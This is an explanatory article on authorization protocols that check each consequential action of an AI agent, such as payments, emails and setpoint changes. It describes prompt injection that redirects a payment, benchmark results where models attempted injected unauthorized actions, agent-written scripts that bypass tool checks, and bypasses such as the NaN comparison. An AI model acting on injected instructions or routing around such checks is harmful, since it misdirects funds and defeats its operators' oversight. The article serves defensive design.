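# Can one authorization protocol govern every consequential action an AI agent takes?

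## What it means to authorize a single agent action

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps toward a goal and other software carries them out. Some steps, such as looking up a part number, are harmless. Others move money, release documents or change the settings of machinery. Authorization, the part of computer security that determines who or what may do a given thing, was developed for people and for programs whose behaviour was fixed in advance. An agent chooses its actions as it runs, partly based on text that strangers wrote. Since early 2026, research papers and Internet-Drafts (working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force) have therefore proposed protocols for deciding whether to allow each consequential action just before it happens. It is still an open question whether one such protocol can cover every kind of action, or whether payments, outgoing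 data and industrial controls each need their own.

In a hypothetical case, an agent at a water-treatment plant has to replace a failing dosing pump. It queries a parts database for a compatible model, sends a technical drawing to a supplier, and pays that supplier 6,000 euros from a daily budget of 10,000. It saves the supplier's details to its memory and fills in a form on the supplier's website. It also lowers the setpoint for chemical dosing from 2.0 to 1.6 milligrams per litre. An interlock, a hard limit in the control system, keeps that setpoint between 1.0 and 2.5.

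### From text to effect

A language model produces only text. The software around it, called the host, supplies descriptions of the available tools. The model emits a structured call, and the host executes it and returns the result to the model (Surapani, Dolabehera Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*). For the pump, the call might name a payment tool and specify a payee, an amount and an invoice number.

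The model doesn't need a bank password for this, because the host has one. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and Wang (2026) emphasize the point at which the agent's output becomes the input to a mechanism that holds credentials and can commit a transaction or drive a device. Their EBL-Core profile ties permission to one exact action. Between the call and its execution, another program can inspect the exact values and stop the call. Under the rule in *Faramesh* (2026), agents may propose any action, but it executes only if a separate boundary explicitly grants permission.

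### Identity, standing permission and per-action authorization

Identity is who is making a request. A valid credential can establish only that the request really comes from the plant's purchasing agent. Standing permission is granted in advance and covers many later actions, such as the agent's use of the payment service. Per-action authorization is a decision on whether one proposed action, with its exact values, may happen now.

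OAuth, the usual framework for giving software limited access to web services, grants standing permission. The agent receives an access token with a scope, a short label such as "payments". Suppose the agent pays the 6,000 euros, the confirmation gets lost on the network, and the agent tries again. The scope covers both calls, which have the same payee, amount and token. But the first leaves 4,000 euros in the day's budget, and the second would exceed the budget by 2,000. The token doesn't reflect this difference because the budget is stored elsewhere. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), an individual's draft for a general protocol of per-action decisions, notes more generally that a token doesn't record what an agent has already spent or whether a human approval has since expired. A token system that tracked these things would itself have become a decision-making component.

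OAuth permissions can be more exact than a one-word scope. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) notes that a scope cannot express a transfer of 45 euros to a particular merchant, and adds a field that can, with the amount, the currency and the creditor's account. A token for exactly 6,000 euros to this supplier would be useless for paying anybody else, but it would look the same if the agent presented it a second time. The bank could count the token's uses and refuse the repeat, but it would then be making a per-action decision from its own records.

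Numerical limits have the same problem. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates an agent's standing "envelope" of authority from the authorization of a particular request, and an agent can satisfy every constraint in the envelope and still lack authorization for the request. A setpoint of 1.6 is well within the interlocked range, but it may be the wrong command while a technician is recalibrating the dosing sensor.

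Popular software for building agents mostly checks only standing permission. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public source code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit to see what happens after a model emits a call. All three restrict which tools an agent gets, but none by default refuses a call because its specific values are unauthorized. Developers can add that check themselves.

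### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Even a very good model can propose bad calls, because it reads its instructions and the material it is processing as a single stream of text. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by planting instructions in that material. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a CV with hidden text telling a recruitment system to approve the candidate. Database software solved a similar problem, SQL injection, by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation to enforce, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the weakness. David C therefore advises putting deterministic limits on what the system can do and relying less on keeping malicious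 text out.

David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. The idea of a confused deputy comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a "nearly true" story about a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the place to put debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and its own licence, and no way to indicate which applied to each write.

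The plant's agent is in the same position as the compiler. If an attacker adds a line with a different bank account to the supplier's web page, the agent may issue a well-formed payment to that account using the plant's valid token, even though no password has leaked and no software has broken.

Mellafe Zuvic tested how a framework handles such a call, using a mock merchant system and a scripted model output that changed the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal dispatch applied the change. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own checker, compared the account with a list of verified ones and refused the identical call. Because the bad call was scripted, the test doesn't measure how often models produce one. For that, Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion benchmark of 27 models, in which attackers presented the unauthorized action as a necessary part of the task. Twelve cheaper models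 attempted it in about 60% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models in about 19%, which is still far too high for anything with access to a bank account.

The list of verified accounts protects the merchant only because the model cannot write to it. Mellafe Zuvic extends this rule to the whole policy, no part of which may come from model output, even indirectly. The merchant would lose this protection if an agent saved a supplier's details to memory and later treated that memory as its list of approved payees.

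### Checking every action, and checking it in time

Computer security has called the missing component a reference monitor since the early 1970s. It checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource. It must resist tampering, run every time, and be small enough for people to verify. The second requirement, called complete mediation, is hard to meet with agents. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker at the point where the host dispatches tools will miss a script that the agent writes and runs itself. If such a script can reach the bank with the stored token, it bypasses even the most careful check on the official payment tool. The paper's monitor sits at the edge of the virtual machine in which the agent runs, where tool calls and the agent's own scripts both become file and network operations.

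Most of the new proposals split the monitor's work between two components. The decision point evaluates a proposed action and returns yes, no or "ask a person". The enforcement point then carries out or blocks the action based on that answer. Both terms come from XACML, an older access-control standard, as does "obligation", a condition attached to a yes. A yes is issued as a permit, the object that lets one action proceed. At the plant, a single decision point could hold the rules and the budget, with separate enforcement points in the payment connector, at the mail gateway and in front of the dosing controller. It is hard to see how a general protocol could work without this split, since no single program can stop both a bank transfer and a valve command.

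The split also creates a delay between checking an action and carrying it out. Suppose the decision point approves the 6,000 euros at 10:00, and a second agent spends 5,000 from the same budget at 10:01. The first payment still goes out at 10:02, based on an approval that is no longer correct. Wu and colleagues list other ways a decision can go stale: evidence expires, a new policy version replaces the old one, or someone alters the action after its approval. A protocol can set the money aside when it makes the decision, or it can require a commit-time check, which checks permission, policy and state again when the action takes effect.

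The lost confirmation from ten o'clock needs a different remedy. The agent sent a payment and nobody at the plant can tell whether it took effect, which is an unresolved outcome. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Payments are not naturally idempotent, so engineers attach a unique key to each request, and any system that receives the same key again treats the request as a repeat. Under Saha's draft, the decision point replies to a repeated key with a "replay" verdict, and the enforcement point must not act a second time. The key fully protects against a duplicate payment only if the bank honours it too. The decision point's record of issuing a permit is not enough to determine what happened at the sink, the system where the effect takes place.

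A system fails closed if it refuses an action whenever the authorization check can't finish. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport, a specification that requires denial when the authorization service is unreachable or the policy is missing. Small programming mistakes can defeat this principle. An early version of ScopeGate refused any payment whose amount exceeded a ceiling. Computers use a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for undefined results, and every greater-than comparison with it is false, so a payment of NaN passed the check. The corrected version allows a payment only if its amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

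### Where the action becomes real

All of this assumes that the action can still be stopped. The consequence boundary is the last point at which anyone or anything can stop an action before it takes effect. Wu and colleagues define their "execution boundary" in nearly the same words, and add that how people deploy the system determines whether every route to the effect passes through that boundary.

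For the email with the drawing, the boundary lies at the plant's outgoing mail server. The server can hold the message for an hour without harm. Once the supplier's server has received it, the plant can request a recall but can't enforce it.

For the bank transfer, the boundary usually lies further out, because the agent's call delivers an instruction that the bank checks before executing. The bank may therefore have the last chance to stop the payment, under its own rules, while the plant's last chance comes when it sends the instruction. After execution, the plant might still recover the money if the supplier or its bank cooperates.

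For the valve, the boundary is the output of the controller that applies the interlock and drives the dosing equipment. An operator can reset the setpoint to 2.0 within seconds, but the water that flowed past in the meantime was dosed at 1.6.

The location matters because it determines how long a decision can wait. The monitor built by Hempel and colleagues can hold a doubtful effect while the agent keeps working, then decide once it has more evidence. It can keep file changes in a separate copy and discard them later. It can also hold some outgoing requests, but once a request is sent, its effect on an outside party is generally irreversible, and if the agent needs the real reply to continue, the decision has to come first. There is also no obvious way to discard a physical effect such as a chemical already released into water. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted injections,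 the monitor cut the attackers' success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. A stricter setting that refused everything it could not justify from the written policy stopped attacks about as well, but with it the agent completed only 42.7% of the ordinary tasks, roughly half as many as it completed without any defence.

### One protocol or several

The best reason for a single protocol is that some limits apply across tools. Suppose the agent pays for the pump through the payment service and then orders a set of gaskets through the supplier's web form. Both purchases draw on the same 10,000 euros. Two protocols with separate books would each record only one purchase, so each could approve its own even if the two together exceeded the budget. Saha's draft calls for one logical decision point per organization or other governed domain, with budgets that span differently named tools. The decision point also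 holds a kill switch that stops every governed action and a record from which an auditor can reconstruct each verdict, so the plant manager would have one place to stop the agent during an incident and one audit trail to read afterward.

A common protocol might also be easier for the people who write the rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) sorts actions by consequence, with plain categories for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. A user sets each category to allow, ask or never, and the rule then covers every tool with that consequence. Five of the actions in the study didn't fit any category and ran automatically. Changing a dosing setpoint wouldn't have fit any of them either.

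That leak illustrates the case for separate protocols, which is that different actions must be judged on different information. To judge the payment, a decision point needs the payee, the amount and the remaining budget. To judge the setpoint, it needs the water flow, a trustworthy sensor reading and a way to tell whether a technician is working on the line. A general message format can carry any of these values, but it is harder to ensure that the decision point uses them. Saha's draft treats the type of action as an opaque label and leaves the policy to whoever runs the decision point, so two plants could both comply with the draft even if only one of them checks the sensor.

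The consequences of a refusal also differ. If the decision point refuses the payment, the money stays in the account and the pump arrives late. If it refuses the setpoint change, the plant keeps dosing at 2.0, which may be the condition the agent was trying to correct. A shared decision point that fails closed when it breaks down would cause both outcomes at once. A protocol built for industrial control could specify a safe fallback for such a failure, but one built for payments would not need to.

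## One decision exchange for every action

The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP) is the clearest of the general proposals. Saha's September 2026 revision uses the same few messages for a payment, an email or a setpoint change. Each enforcement point must get a verdict from the decision point before it acts, and report back afterwards.

### Decide, permit, act, report

When the plant's agent tries to pay 6,000 euros for the pump, the payment connector sends a decide request with the payee, the amount and a unique request id. The decision point runs its checks, sets aside 6,000 euros of the daily budget, and records in durable storage that it is about to permit this payment. It returns a permit only after that write. The connector then instructs the bank and sends exactly one report, giving the outcome as success, failure, timeout or "not attempted". The decision point files the report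 with the original entry.

The decision point records the intent first because something may go wrong between the permit and the report. If the connector crashes just after contacting the bank, an operator can find the intent with no result and call the bank. If the decision point recorded everything at the end, the crash would leave no record of a payment that may have gone through.

AADP also forbids combining both phases in one call, because the decision point would then have to hold its state open while it waited for a bank. The protocol's reference engine, onedoor, came out of software that has run Saha's home since July 2026. *I Gave an LLM the Keys to My House*, which Saha posted as shamik123 (2026), explains that an unresponsive smart plug can't lock up the engine's database because the call to the plug runs outside any database transaction.

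Without a deadline, a permit with no report would keep its hold on the budget. A faulty or hostile caller could then collect permits, use none of them, and block every legitimate payment for the rest of the day. AADP therefore sets a deadline on each permit. If no report arrives by then, the decision point must log the expiry, void the permit and release the money. But in the crash case, if the payment reached the bank and the connector never recovered, the decision point releases 6,000 euros that the plant has already spent. The draft makes the release mandatory and doesn't require anyone to check with the bank first.

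Nobody may edit the record, so corrections are added as new entries. Each entry identifies the policy that produced its verdict, and the decision point has to keep old policies for as long as any entry refers to them. Otherwise an operator could loosen a limit, let a payment through and restore the limit without an auditor being able to detect it.

### The parts-database query as a message

Before paying anyone, the agent looked up a compatible pump. In AADP's format, the request could look like this:

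```json
{
  "protocol": "aadp/0.1",
  "request_id": "7d3e1f60-52c4-4b8e-a1f9-0c6d2b9e4a15",
  "action_type": "parts.search",
  "params": { "part": "dosing pump", "replaces": "DP-200" },
  "source": "llm",
  "rationale": "find a replacement for the failing pump",
  "session_id": "sess-pump-01",
  "created_at": "2026-09-14T07:40:00Z",
  "parent_id": null
}
```

The decision point uses the action type to look up its policy and treats the parameters as untrusted. It stores the source and the rationale but may not let either affect the verdict, because the model may have written both under an attacker's influence. As Saha puts it, "the initiator must gain nothing by saying the right words". If the policy classes this search as a harmless read, the response is short:

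```json
{
  "protocol": "aadp/0.1",
  "request_id": "7d3e1f60-52c4-4b8e-a1f9-0c6d2b9e4a15",
  "verdict": "observe",
  "reason": "observe",
  "detail": "",
  "nominal_tier": 0,
  "effective_tier": 0,
  "permit_id": null,
  "obligations": [],
  "approval_id": null,
  "evidence_id": "aud-1041"
}
```

The search involves no permit, and the connector doesn't have to report on it. That is fine as long as the policy's author judged the search correctly. The author could be wrong if another company runs the database, because the search terms would then leave the plant.

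### Tiers, verdicts and obligations

Each type of action has an autonomy tier, and a higher number means less freedom for the agent. Tier 0, "observe", covers reads with no outside effect. Tier 1, "auto", covers actions that may run automatically but must be reversible. Tier 2, "auto_capped", allows automatic execution within budgets, and tier 3, "confirm", requires a person's approval. A response contains both the configured tier and the tier the decision point applied, so a reader of the record can see when a check has raised the tier.

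The decision point answers with one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | What the enforcement point does |
|---|---|---|
| permit | The action may proceed now | Acts, then reports once |
| deny | The action must not proceed | Nothing |
| propose | A person must approve first | Holds the action and passes on the approval id |
| dry_run | This is a rehearsal | Doesn't act, but may simulate the action |
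| observe | This is a read with no effect | Proceeds, with no report required |
| replay | The decision point has already decided this request | Keeps to the original verdict and doesn't act again |

A "propose" verdict opens an approval with a deadline. If the plant manager approves in time, the decision point evaluates the action again under a new request id, so a kill switch engaged between the approval and the restart still stops the action. Each approval works once. An agent could overwhelm the manager with proposals, so Saha recommends limiting how many it can generate.

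A permit can also carry obligations, and the draft defines four types. The "report_result" obligation applies to every permit, and "execute_within" sets the deadline described above. The "undo_available_until" obligation gives a period during which the enforcement point should keep whatever it needs to reverse the action. The "isolate" obligation requires the action to run inside an isolation boundary, such as a sandbox, that meets a stated profile. If an enforcement point doesn't recognize an obligation, it must not act and must report which one it couldn't meet.

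That last rule lets a general protocol accommodate some specialized needs. The water plant could define its own obligation, such as "x-waterworks.line_clear", which requires the dosing connector to confirm that no technician is working on the line. A connector that doesn't support this check would reject the setpoint change. Someone still has to implement the check and write the policy that requires it.

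### The nine invariants

Saha calls the following rules the normative core of the protocol. A decision point may work in any way internally as long as these hold:

1. It checks the kill switch first, and no policy entry can override the switch.
2. It denies any action for which no policy exists.
3. It sends an action at tier "auto" to a person if nobody has registered a way to reverse it.
4. It checks parameters against their limits before it proposes an action to a person.
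5. It reserves no budget for a rehearsal.
6. It reserves every budget that an action draws on, or none of them.
7. When it raises an action's tier, it gives the responsible check as the reason.
8. It treats an undo as a new action and runs every check on it.
9. It stores its record of a permit before returning the permit.

Default denial would have stopped the five uncategorized actions that ran automatically in the study of user-written permission policies. Saha's home system was more lenient. In shamik123's demonstration, an unknown tool called "delete_everything" goes to a person for approval. The draft's flat refusal seems better because an action without a policy has no declared limits, so the fourth invariant would not help the person approving it.

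If limits are checked before a person is involved, the approver never has to catch absurd values. shamik123's policy allows payments of up to 500 euros with approval. In the test, a 5,000-euro payment was denied immediately and never appeared on the approval screen. At the plant, if the agent sent a setpoint of 16 by mistake instead of 1.6, it would also be denied before reaching the approver.

Tests of a system outside AADP provide some evidence for these two rules. Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate also denies unlisted tools and checks values against fixed limits. It blocked all 48 prepared evasions, which included look-alike characters and malformed amounts. It also blocked all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that had 40 rounds and could read the reason for each refusal. The tests used mock payments and a single adaptive attacker. ScopeGate limits the size of each payment but doesn't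 keep a running total, so it would allow a second payment of 6,000 euros with its own idempotency key.

Under AADP's budget rule, if a payment counts towards both a daily budget and a limit for one supplier, the decision point checks both before it reserves anything. If either check fails, it leaves both unchanged. It must also avoid reserving the same money twice when requests arrive simultaneously. onedoor does this by checking and reserving under a single database lock.

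To undo an action, an enforcement point sends a new request that identifies the original permit. The undo needs its own checks because it can also do harm. For example, a refund can go to the wrong account, and an old setpoint may no longer suit the water. The kill switch comes before everything else, and undos have no privileged path around it. After someone engages the switch, the agent's software can't restore the plant's dosing setpoint through AADP, so an operator has to do it at the controls.

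### Can a capped payment be irreversible?

According to the abstract of Saha's draft, an irreversible action never executes autonomously. The third invariant is narrower, since it applies only to tier 1. Neither the definition of tier 2 nor any other invariant requires tier 2 actions to be reversible.

The pump payment is an example of this gap. If the plant puts payments at tier 2 with a daily budget of 10,000 euros, the decision point finds that the 6,000-euro payment fits the budget and returns a permit without involving a person. The plant may be unable to get the money back. This contradicts the abstract but satisfies all nine invariants. The Saha revision of August 2026 has the same abstract and tiers, so the mismatch didn't come from the latest round of editing.

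The draft's worked examples don't settle the matter. In one, a 4,000-euro transfer rises from tier 2 to tier 3, where a person approves it. But the reason code is "effect_floor", not "no_compensating_command", which is the code for a missing undo. The transfer reaches a person only because somebody configured the policy to set a minimum tier for this class of effect.

In another example, a 40-euro transfer runs automatically at tier 1 with a 15-minute undo window. Tier 1 requires reversibility, but elsewhere in the draft Saha warns policy authors not to call an action reversible if its undo depends on a party they don't control. A supplier who has already moved the money is such a party. The decision point can check that someone has registered a reversal, but it can't check whether the reversal will work.

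Tier 2 is defensible as written because a cap limits the loss. A plant might accept losing up to 10,000 euros a day so that its manager doesn't have to approve every invoice. But this principle differs from the one in the abstract, and it works only for harm that adds up in countable units. A limit of ten drawings a day does little to reduce the damage from sending one secret drawing to a competitor. Anyone who wants the abstract's rule has to add it, either by extending the reversal check to tier 2 or by setting a minimum of tier 3 for every irreversible effect. shamik123 keeps everything involving money at tier 3 permanently.

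### Three meanings of "exactly once"

People who ask for an action to happen exactly once may want any of three guarantees. At-most-once permit consumption means a permit covers a single attempt. Exactly-once decision and report state means each request has one recorded verdict and each permit has one recorded resolution. AADP can provide these two guarantees from its own records. Exactly-once external effect means the supplier gets paid once, which depends on the bank.

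For instance, after the ten o'clock confirmation is lost, the connector must not send the payment again, even with a new permit, unless it can establish that the first attempt had no effect. If it can't, it reports "timeout" and leaves the matter to the bank or an operator.

Saha recommends that the connector derive the payment's idempotency key from the permit. The permit id doesn't authorize anything at the bank, and the connector must not present it as a credential. If a mail server ignores idempotency keys, retrying an email sends the supplier a second copy of the drawing, even if the plant has kept careful records.

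The draft is inconsistent about repeated decide requests. The table of verdicts includes "replay", but the section on idempotency requires the decision point to return the original verdict unchanged, with an optional flag to mark it as a repeat. Without the flag, an old "permit" looks like a new one, so enforcement points from different suppliers would need their own record of whether they had already acted.

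### Failures and the limits of trust

AADP requires each deployment to choose explicitly what an enforcement point does when it can't reach the decision point. Under fail_closed, the recommended setting, it performs no governed action. Under fail_static, it may use a stored list of simple permissions at tiers 0 and 1, with no budget, approval or obligation involved, and it must deliver its records later. The parts search could then continue while payments stopped, but the risk is that the enforcement point won't be notified if someone engages the kill switch. Under fail_open, which no conformant implementation may make the default, it acts anyway.

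AADP distinguishes these breakdowns from ordinary refusals. If the decision point can't parse a request, it returns a denial with the reason "malformed". If the decision point has lost its budget ledger, it should count as unreachable, so that a fault doesn't look like a policy outcome in the record.

Even when everything works, Saha limits the guarantees to one governed domain whose components trust one another. The plant's permit therefore has no force at the bank, which belongs to a different domain and makes its own decisions. Within a domain, several machines may serve together as its single decision point, but only if their records of budgets, approvals and the kill switch always match.

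AADP does not protect against a compromised enforcement point. An attacker who controls a connector could request permission to pay the supplier and then pay somebody else, or skip the request, since the connector already holds the bank credentials. The protocol limits the damage from a misled model only if the connectors follow the protocol and the agent has no other route to the bank.

A related weakness is that anyone who holds a permit can use it. The draft therefore requires an encrypted connection on which both ends prove their identity, and recommends binding each permit to the enforcement point that received it. The draft leaves intermediaries that decrypt the traffic out of scope, but Saha plans to address that case with a signed permit tied to the exact action.

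### AADP beside XACML and AuthZEN

AADP takes vocabulary from XACML and adds budgets that several tools share, tiers that depend on reversibility, and a report after the action.

AuthZEN, a project of the OpenID Foundation, a digital identity standards body, has finished an interface between decision points and enforcement points. An enforcement point describes who wants to do what to which resource, with optional context, and gets back true or false. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) allows a response to include obligations but leaves their format and meaning to implementers. An enforcement point that doesn't understand them may reject the decision, whereas under AADP it must not act.

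AuthZEN also doesn't specify how a decision point manages its state. A product could keep a budget behind the interface and subtract 6,000 euros for each payment it approves. But the interface has endpoints for evaluating requests and searching permissions, and none for reporting outcomes, so the product would need some other way to detect that the bank had rejected a payment.

Newer AuthZEN drafts fill some of the gaps. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) lets a decision point mark a denial as "requestable". The enforcement point can then request approval and receives a handle that still works after a restart, even days later. Approval leads to a fresh evaluation, much as it does after AADP's "propose". *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting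 agents to tools, and maps tool calls and their parameters to AuthZEN requests. The OpenID Foundation (2026) announced in June that its working group had adopted both as official drafts. The Foundation's *Getting Cozy with COAZ* later presented the group's general framework, with a separate binding for MCP.

AuthZEN has institutional support that an individual's draft lacks, and its context fields could carry much of AADP. Two products would still have to agree on what those fields mean, and the report would need its own endpoint.

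### What exists in software

onedoor is the only decision point on the draft's list of implementations. Saha has written five enforcement points for it, of which three come packaged with the engine: a library, an MCP proxy and an add-on for LangChain. The other two are experimental. One of them, for the LiteLLM gateway, sends its report when it receives the permit instead of after the action, so it breaks the protocol, and its reports can't show what happened.

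Speed doesn't look like an obstacle. On one machine, Saha measured about half a millisecond for a full cycle of decision and report, excluding the action itself. Throughput rose from roughly 1,940 to 2,840 cycles per second when results were written in batches, though each intent was still stored individually before its permit was issued.

The packaged enforcement points still lack some of the draft's security features. They don't yet bind permits to their recipients or configure the protected connection that the draft requires. An outside contributor has built a test fixture for the draft's record-keeping rules, but nobody has yet reported a second engine that could be used to test whether independent implementations reach the same verdicts.

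Even the reference engine differs from the draft on one basic point. AADP writes amounts of money as text, such as "40.00", to avoid rounding errors. At the time of the September revision, onedoor's limit checks rejected that form inside an action's parameters, so the engine would have refused the draft's own example payment. Saha left the correction out of a quick patch because it would make the engine allow actions it had been refusing.

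## Tying permission to one exact action until it takes effect

onedoor's failure to read "40.00" is harmless, because the engine refuses whatever it can't read. It is more dangerous when an action passes every check and then changes, so that the connector executes something nobody approved.

The pump payment's approval can go stale even if no second agent spends from the same budget. The first agent may read a doctored web page and replace the account number, or the finance office may introduce a 5,000-euro limit for new suppliers. The bank's confirmation of the supplier's account may expire, or the supplier may reissue the invoice for a different pump under the same invoice number. In all these cases, the payment shouldn't go out even though the approval is genuine.

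*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for such faults in the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code, all since fixed by the vendors. In five, something changed after the approval. For example, after a user approved running a script, the product would still run it even if someone had rewritten its contents. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered what the product executed. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is. But they do suggest that checking only whether an approval still exists just before execution would have missed most of these faults, so the check must also confirm what the approval was for.

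### Canonical actions and digests

Software must be able to tell whether two descriptions mean the same action. Agents usually describe actions in JSON, a text format in which field order and spacing don't affect the meaning, so two descriptions of the same payment can contain different bytes. A canonical action removes these differences by using a fixed field order and format. A cryptographic hash function then turns the canonical text into an action digest, a short string that changes completely if even one digit of the account number changes.

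*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), a draft for the EMILIA Protocol, uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme and the SHA-256 hash for this. The hard part is input that two programs might read differently. If a request has two "amount" fields, one program may keep the first and another the last, so a checker could compute the digest of a 60-euro payment while the connector sends 6,000 euros. EMILIA implementations must reject duplicate fields, broken Unicode characters and any number that isn't a whole number of moderate size. An amount with cents is therefore sent as text, as in AADP.

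A digest protects only the fields that went into it. Etcheverry and Ives (2026), in *Action Reference*, derive an identifier from the agent, the type of action, its scope and a timestamp. If the scope is just "payments", an attacker can replace the account number without changing the identifier. The identifier would still be adequate for finding an entry in a log.

Digests also can't be compared directly when their formats cover different fields. Schrock's companion draft, *The Canonical Action Identifier (CAID)* (2026), proposes a fixed definition for each type of action that lists the fields that matter, along with rules for translating other formats into it. If a translation is missing or loses information, an EMILIA verifier must treat the comparison as undecided. *OASNT-CAID* (Thallapelly, 2026) specifies one way to derive the identifier for a particular token format, so that every executor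 performs the same check.

So far, agreement has been limited to specific contexts. *Canonical Payload Binding* (Mih and Sokolov, 2026) describes a hackathon in Vienna at which four codebases produced identical bytes, but only in contexts they had declared and shared. Payments, emails and valve commands can easily use the same hash function, but people who know each kind of action have to decide which fields make two payments or two valve commands "the same".

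### EBL-Core's decision function

With an exact action in hand, a decision point still needs to know what must hold before it says yes. Wu and colleagues define this for EBL-Core, their September 2026 profile, as a single function:

$$\Gamma_K(P, I, x, Ev, Ctx, t) \rightarrow (d, r, \pi)$$

The inputs for the pump payment might look like this.

| Symbol | Input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Trusted intent | Pay this supplier up to 6,500 euros for one pump by Friday |
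| x | Candidate action | 6,000 euros to this account for this invoice |
| K | Root policy | Pay only verified accounts |
| P | Operational policy | Spend at most 10,000 euros a day |
| Ev | Evidence | The bank's confirmation of the account |
| Ctx | Context | The money left in today's budget |
| t | Time | 10:00 |

The function returns a decision d (ALLOW or DENY), a reason r and a derivation π, which records the steps so that another program can check them. It returns ALLOW only if the inputs are well formed, the candidate fits the intent, both policies permit it, and every required piece of evidence is valid. Evidence that is unknown, missing, expired or in conflict with other evidence doesn't count as valid.

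The candidate must be complete. If the agent plans to fill in the account number later, there is no candidate to approve yet. The evaluator may not read its own clock, look anything up on the network or call a language model. Anything that could affect the decision, including the time, must be among the inputs. A second evaluator with the same inputs must reach the same decision for the same reason.

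Both policies can require evidence. EBL-Core calls these requirements "obligations", though AADP uses that word differently. If the root policy requires the set $Q_K$ and the operational policy requires $Q_P$, the candidate has to satisfy everything in $Q_K \cup Q_P$. The operational policy may add to the root policy's requirements but can't remove, rename or reinterpret them.

Suppose it could. A site supervisor in charge of the daily rules could drop the account check to get an urgent order through, and the decision record would still show the root policy as satisfied. Redefining a "verified account" as any account the agent had seen before would do the same damage less visibly. Under EBL-Core's rule, the actions allowed with an operational policy are always a subset of those allowed without one:

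$$Allow(K, P) \subseteq Allow(K, \varnothing)$$

Under this rule, even a real emergency exception needs a new version of the root policy, approved by whoever controls it. The rule also doesn't protect against a bad root policy.

### Contract, grant and redemption

An ALLOW alone doesn't let the action proceed. It goes into an Execution Release Contract, which contains digests of the inputs, the decision, the derivation and a validity period. A separate component checks the contract and may then issue an Execution Grant, EBL-Core's name for the permit. The connector redeems the grant when it performs the action.

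Wu and colleagues separate the contract, which records the adjudicator's decision and its conditions, from the grant, which carries the authority to act. An auditor can therefore hold a copy of the contract without being able to pay anyone. A contract can also record a refusal, in which case no one can issue a grant from it. A product may combine both in one credential as long as it preserves the distinction.

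A grant starts as "issued" and ends permanently as "consumed", "expired" or "revoked". When it is redeemed, the enforcement point checks that the candidate, policy versions, evidence and context still match the contract and that every condition still holds. This check, the consumption of the grant and the effect must form one indivisible step. If the connector checks first and pays a moment later, what it checked may have changed in between.

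In the paper's worked example, a treasury asks to send up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, to a recipient called Alice, and the agent proposes sending 7,500. The root policy caps transfers at 10,000 and requires an approved recipient and a sufficient balance. The operational policy lowers the cap to 9,000 and adds a quorum of approvers. If someone changes Alice to Bob after the decision, the digest changes and the grant can't be used.

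The example also shows how strict the profile is. Its context includes the account's exact balance and a ledger version, and both must be unchanged when the grant is redeemed. An unrelated one-dollar deposit would therefore invalidate the grant. So would a new operational policy, even if it still permitted the transfer. On a quiet account, getting a new decision is little trouble, but a busy account might need one constantly.

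Wu and colleagues built EBL-Core only for financial transfers, as a Python program. It passed all of their tests:

- In 34 static vectors, which are prepared inputs with known answers, the decision and reason matched every time.
- In 15 lifecycle checks, the program handled altered contracts, expired grants and similar cases as specified.
- In 100 trials, 32 requests tried to redeem one grant simultaneously, and each trial produced exactly one success and one test effect.
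- In 100 races between a revocation and a redemption, each grant ended in a single valid state, and no effect followed a revocation.

The two race tests ran against a store in the program's own memory, where one lock covered both the grant and the effect, but the plant has no such lock over its bank. The same authors wrote the separate checker that recomputed the decisions, and it shares the code for canonical forms and digests, so the tests can't show that independent teams would agree. During development, the adjudicator and the checker classified an empty target differently, one as a malformed input and the other as a mismatch with the intent.

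The profile for physical devices is only an outline. It would tie permission to a specific command, device, set of parameters and duration, and test for stale sensor readings.

The authors also list what a conforming system leaves unproven:

- that the intent object captures what a person wanted;
- that the evidence is true;
- that the root policy is right or complete;
- that every route to the effect passes through the boundary;
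- that the keys, policy authorities and evidence providers are uncompromised;
- that the sink carries out the approved action faithfully;
- that the action has its intended result.

A miscalibrated dosing sensor, for instance, could supply perfectly "valid" evidence for a bad setpoint.

### Which earlier evidence still counts

EBL-Core asks whether everything is as it was. Santos-Grueiro, whose paper first appeared in July 2026, asks whether at least one complete justification holds at the moment of commit. A justification has five parts:

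1. **Grant.** A live permission names the exact effect.
2. **Premises.** The facts behind the permission, such as the invoice version, are still current.
3. **Dependencies.** Any step that had to finish first has finished.
4. **Binding.** The request the sink is about to execute matches the permitted target, operation and contents.
5. **Eligibility.** Nobody has cancelled or replaced the branch of work that produced the request.

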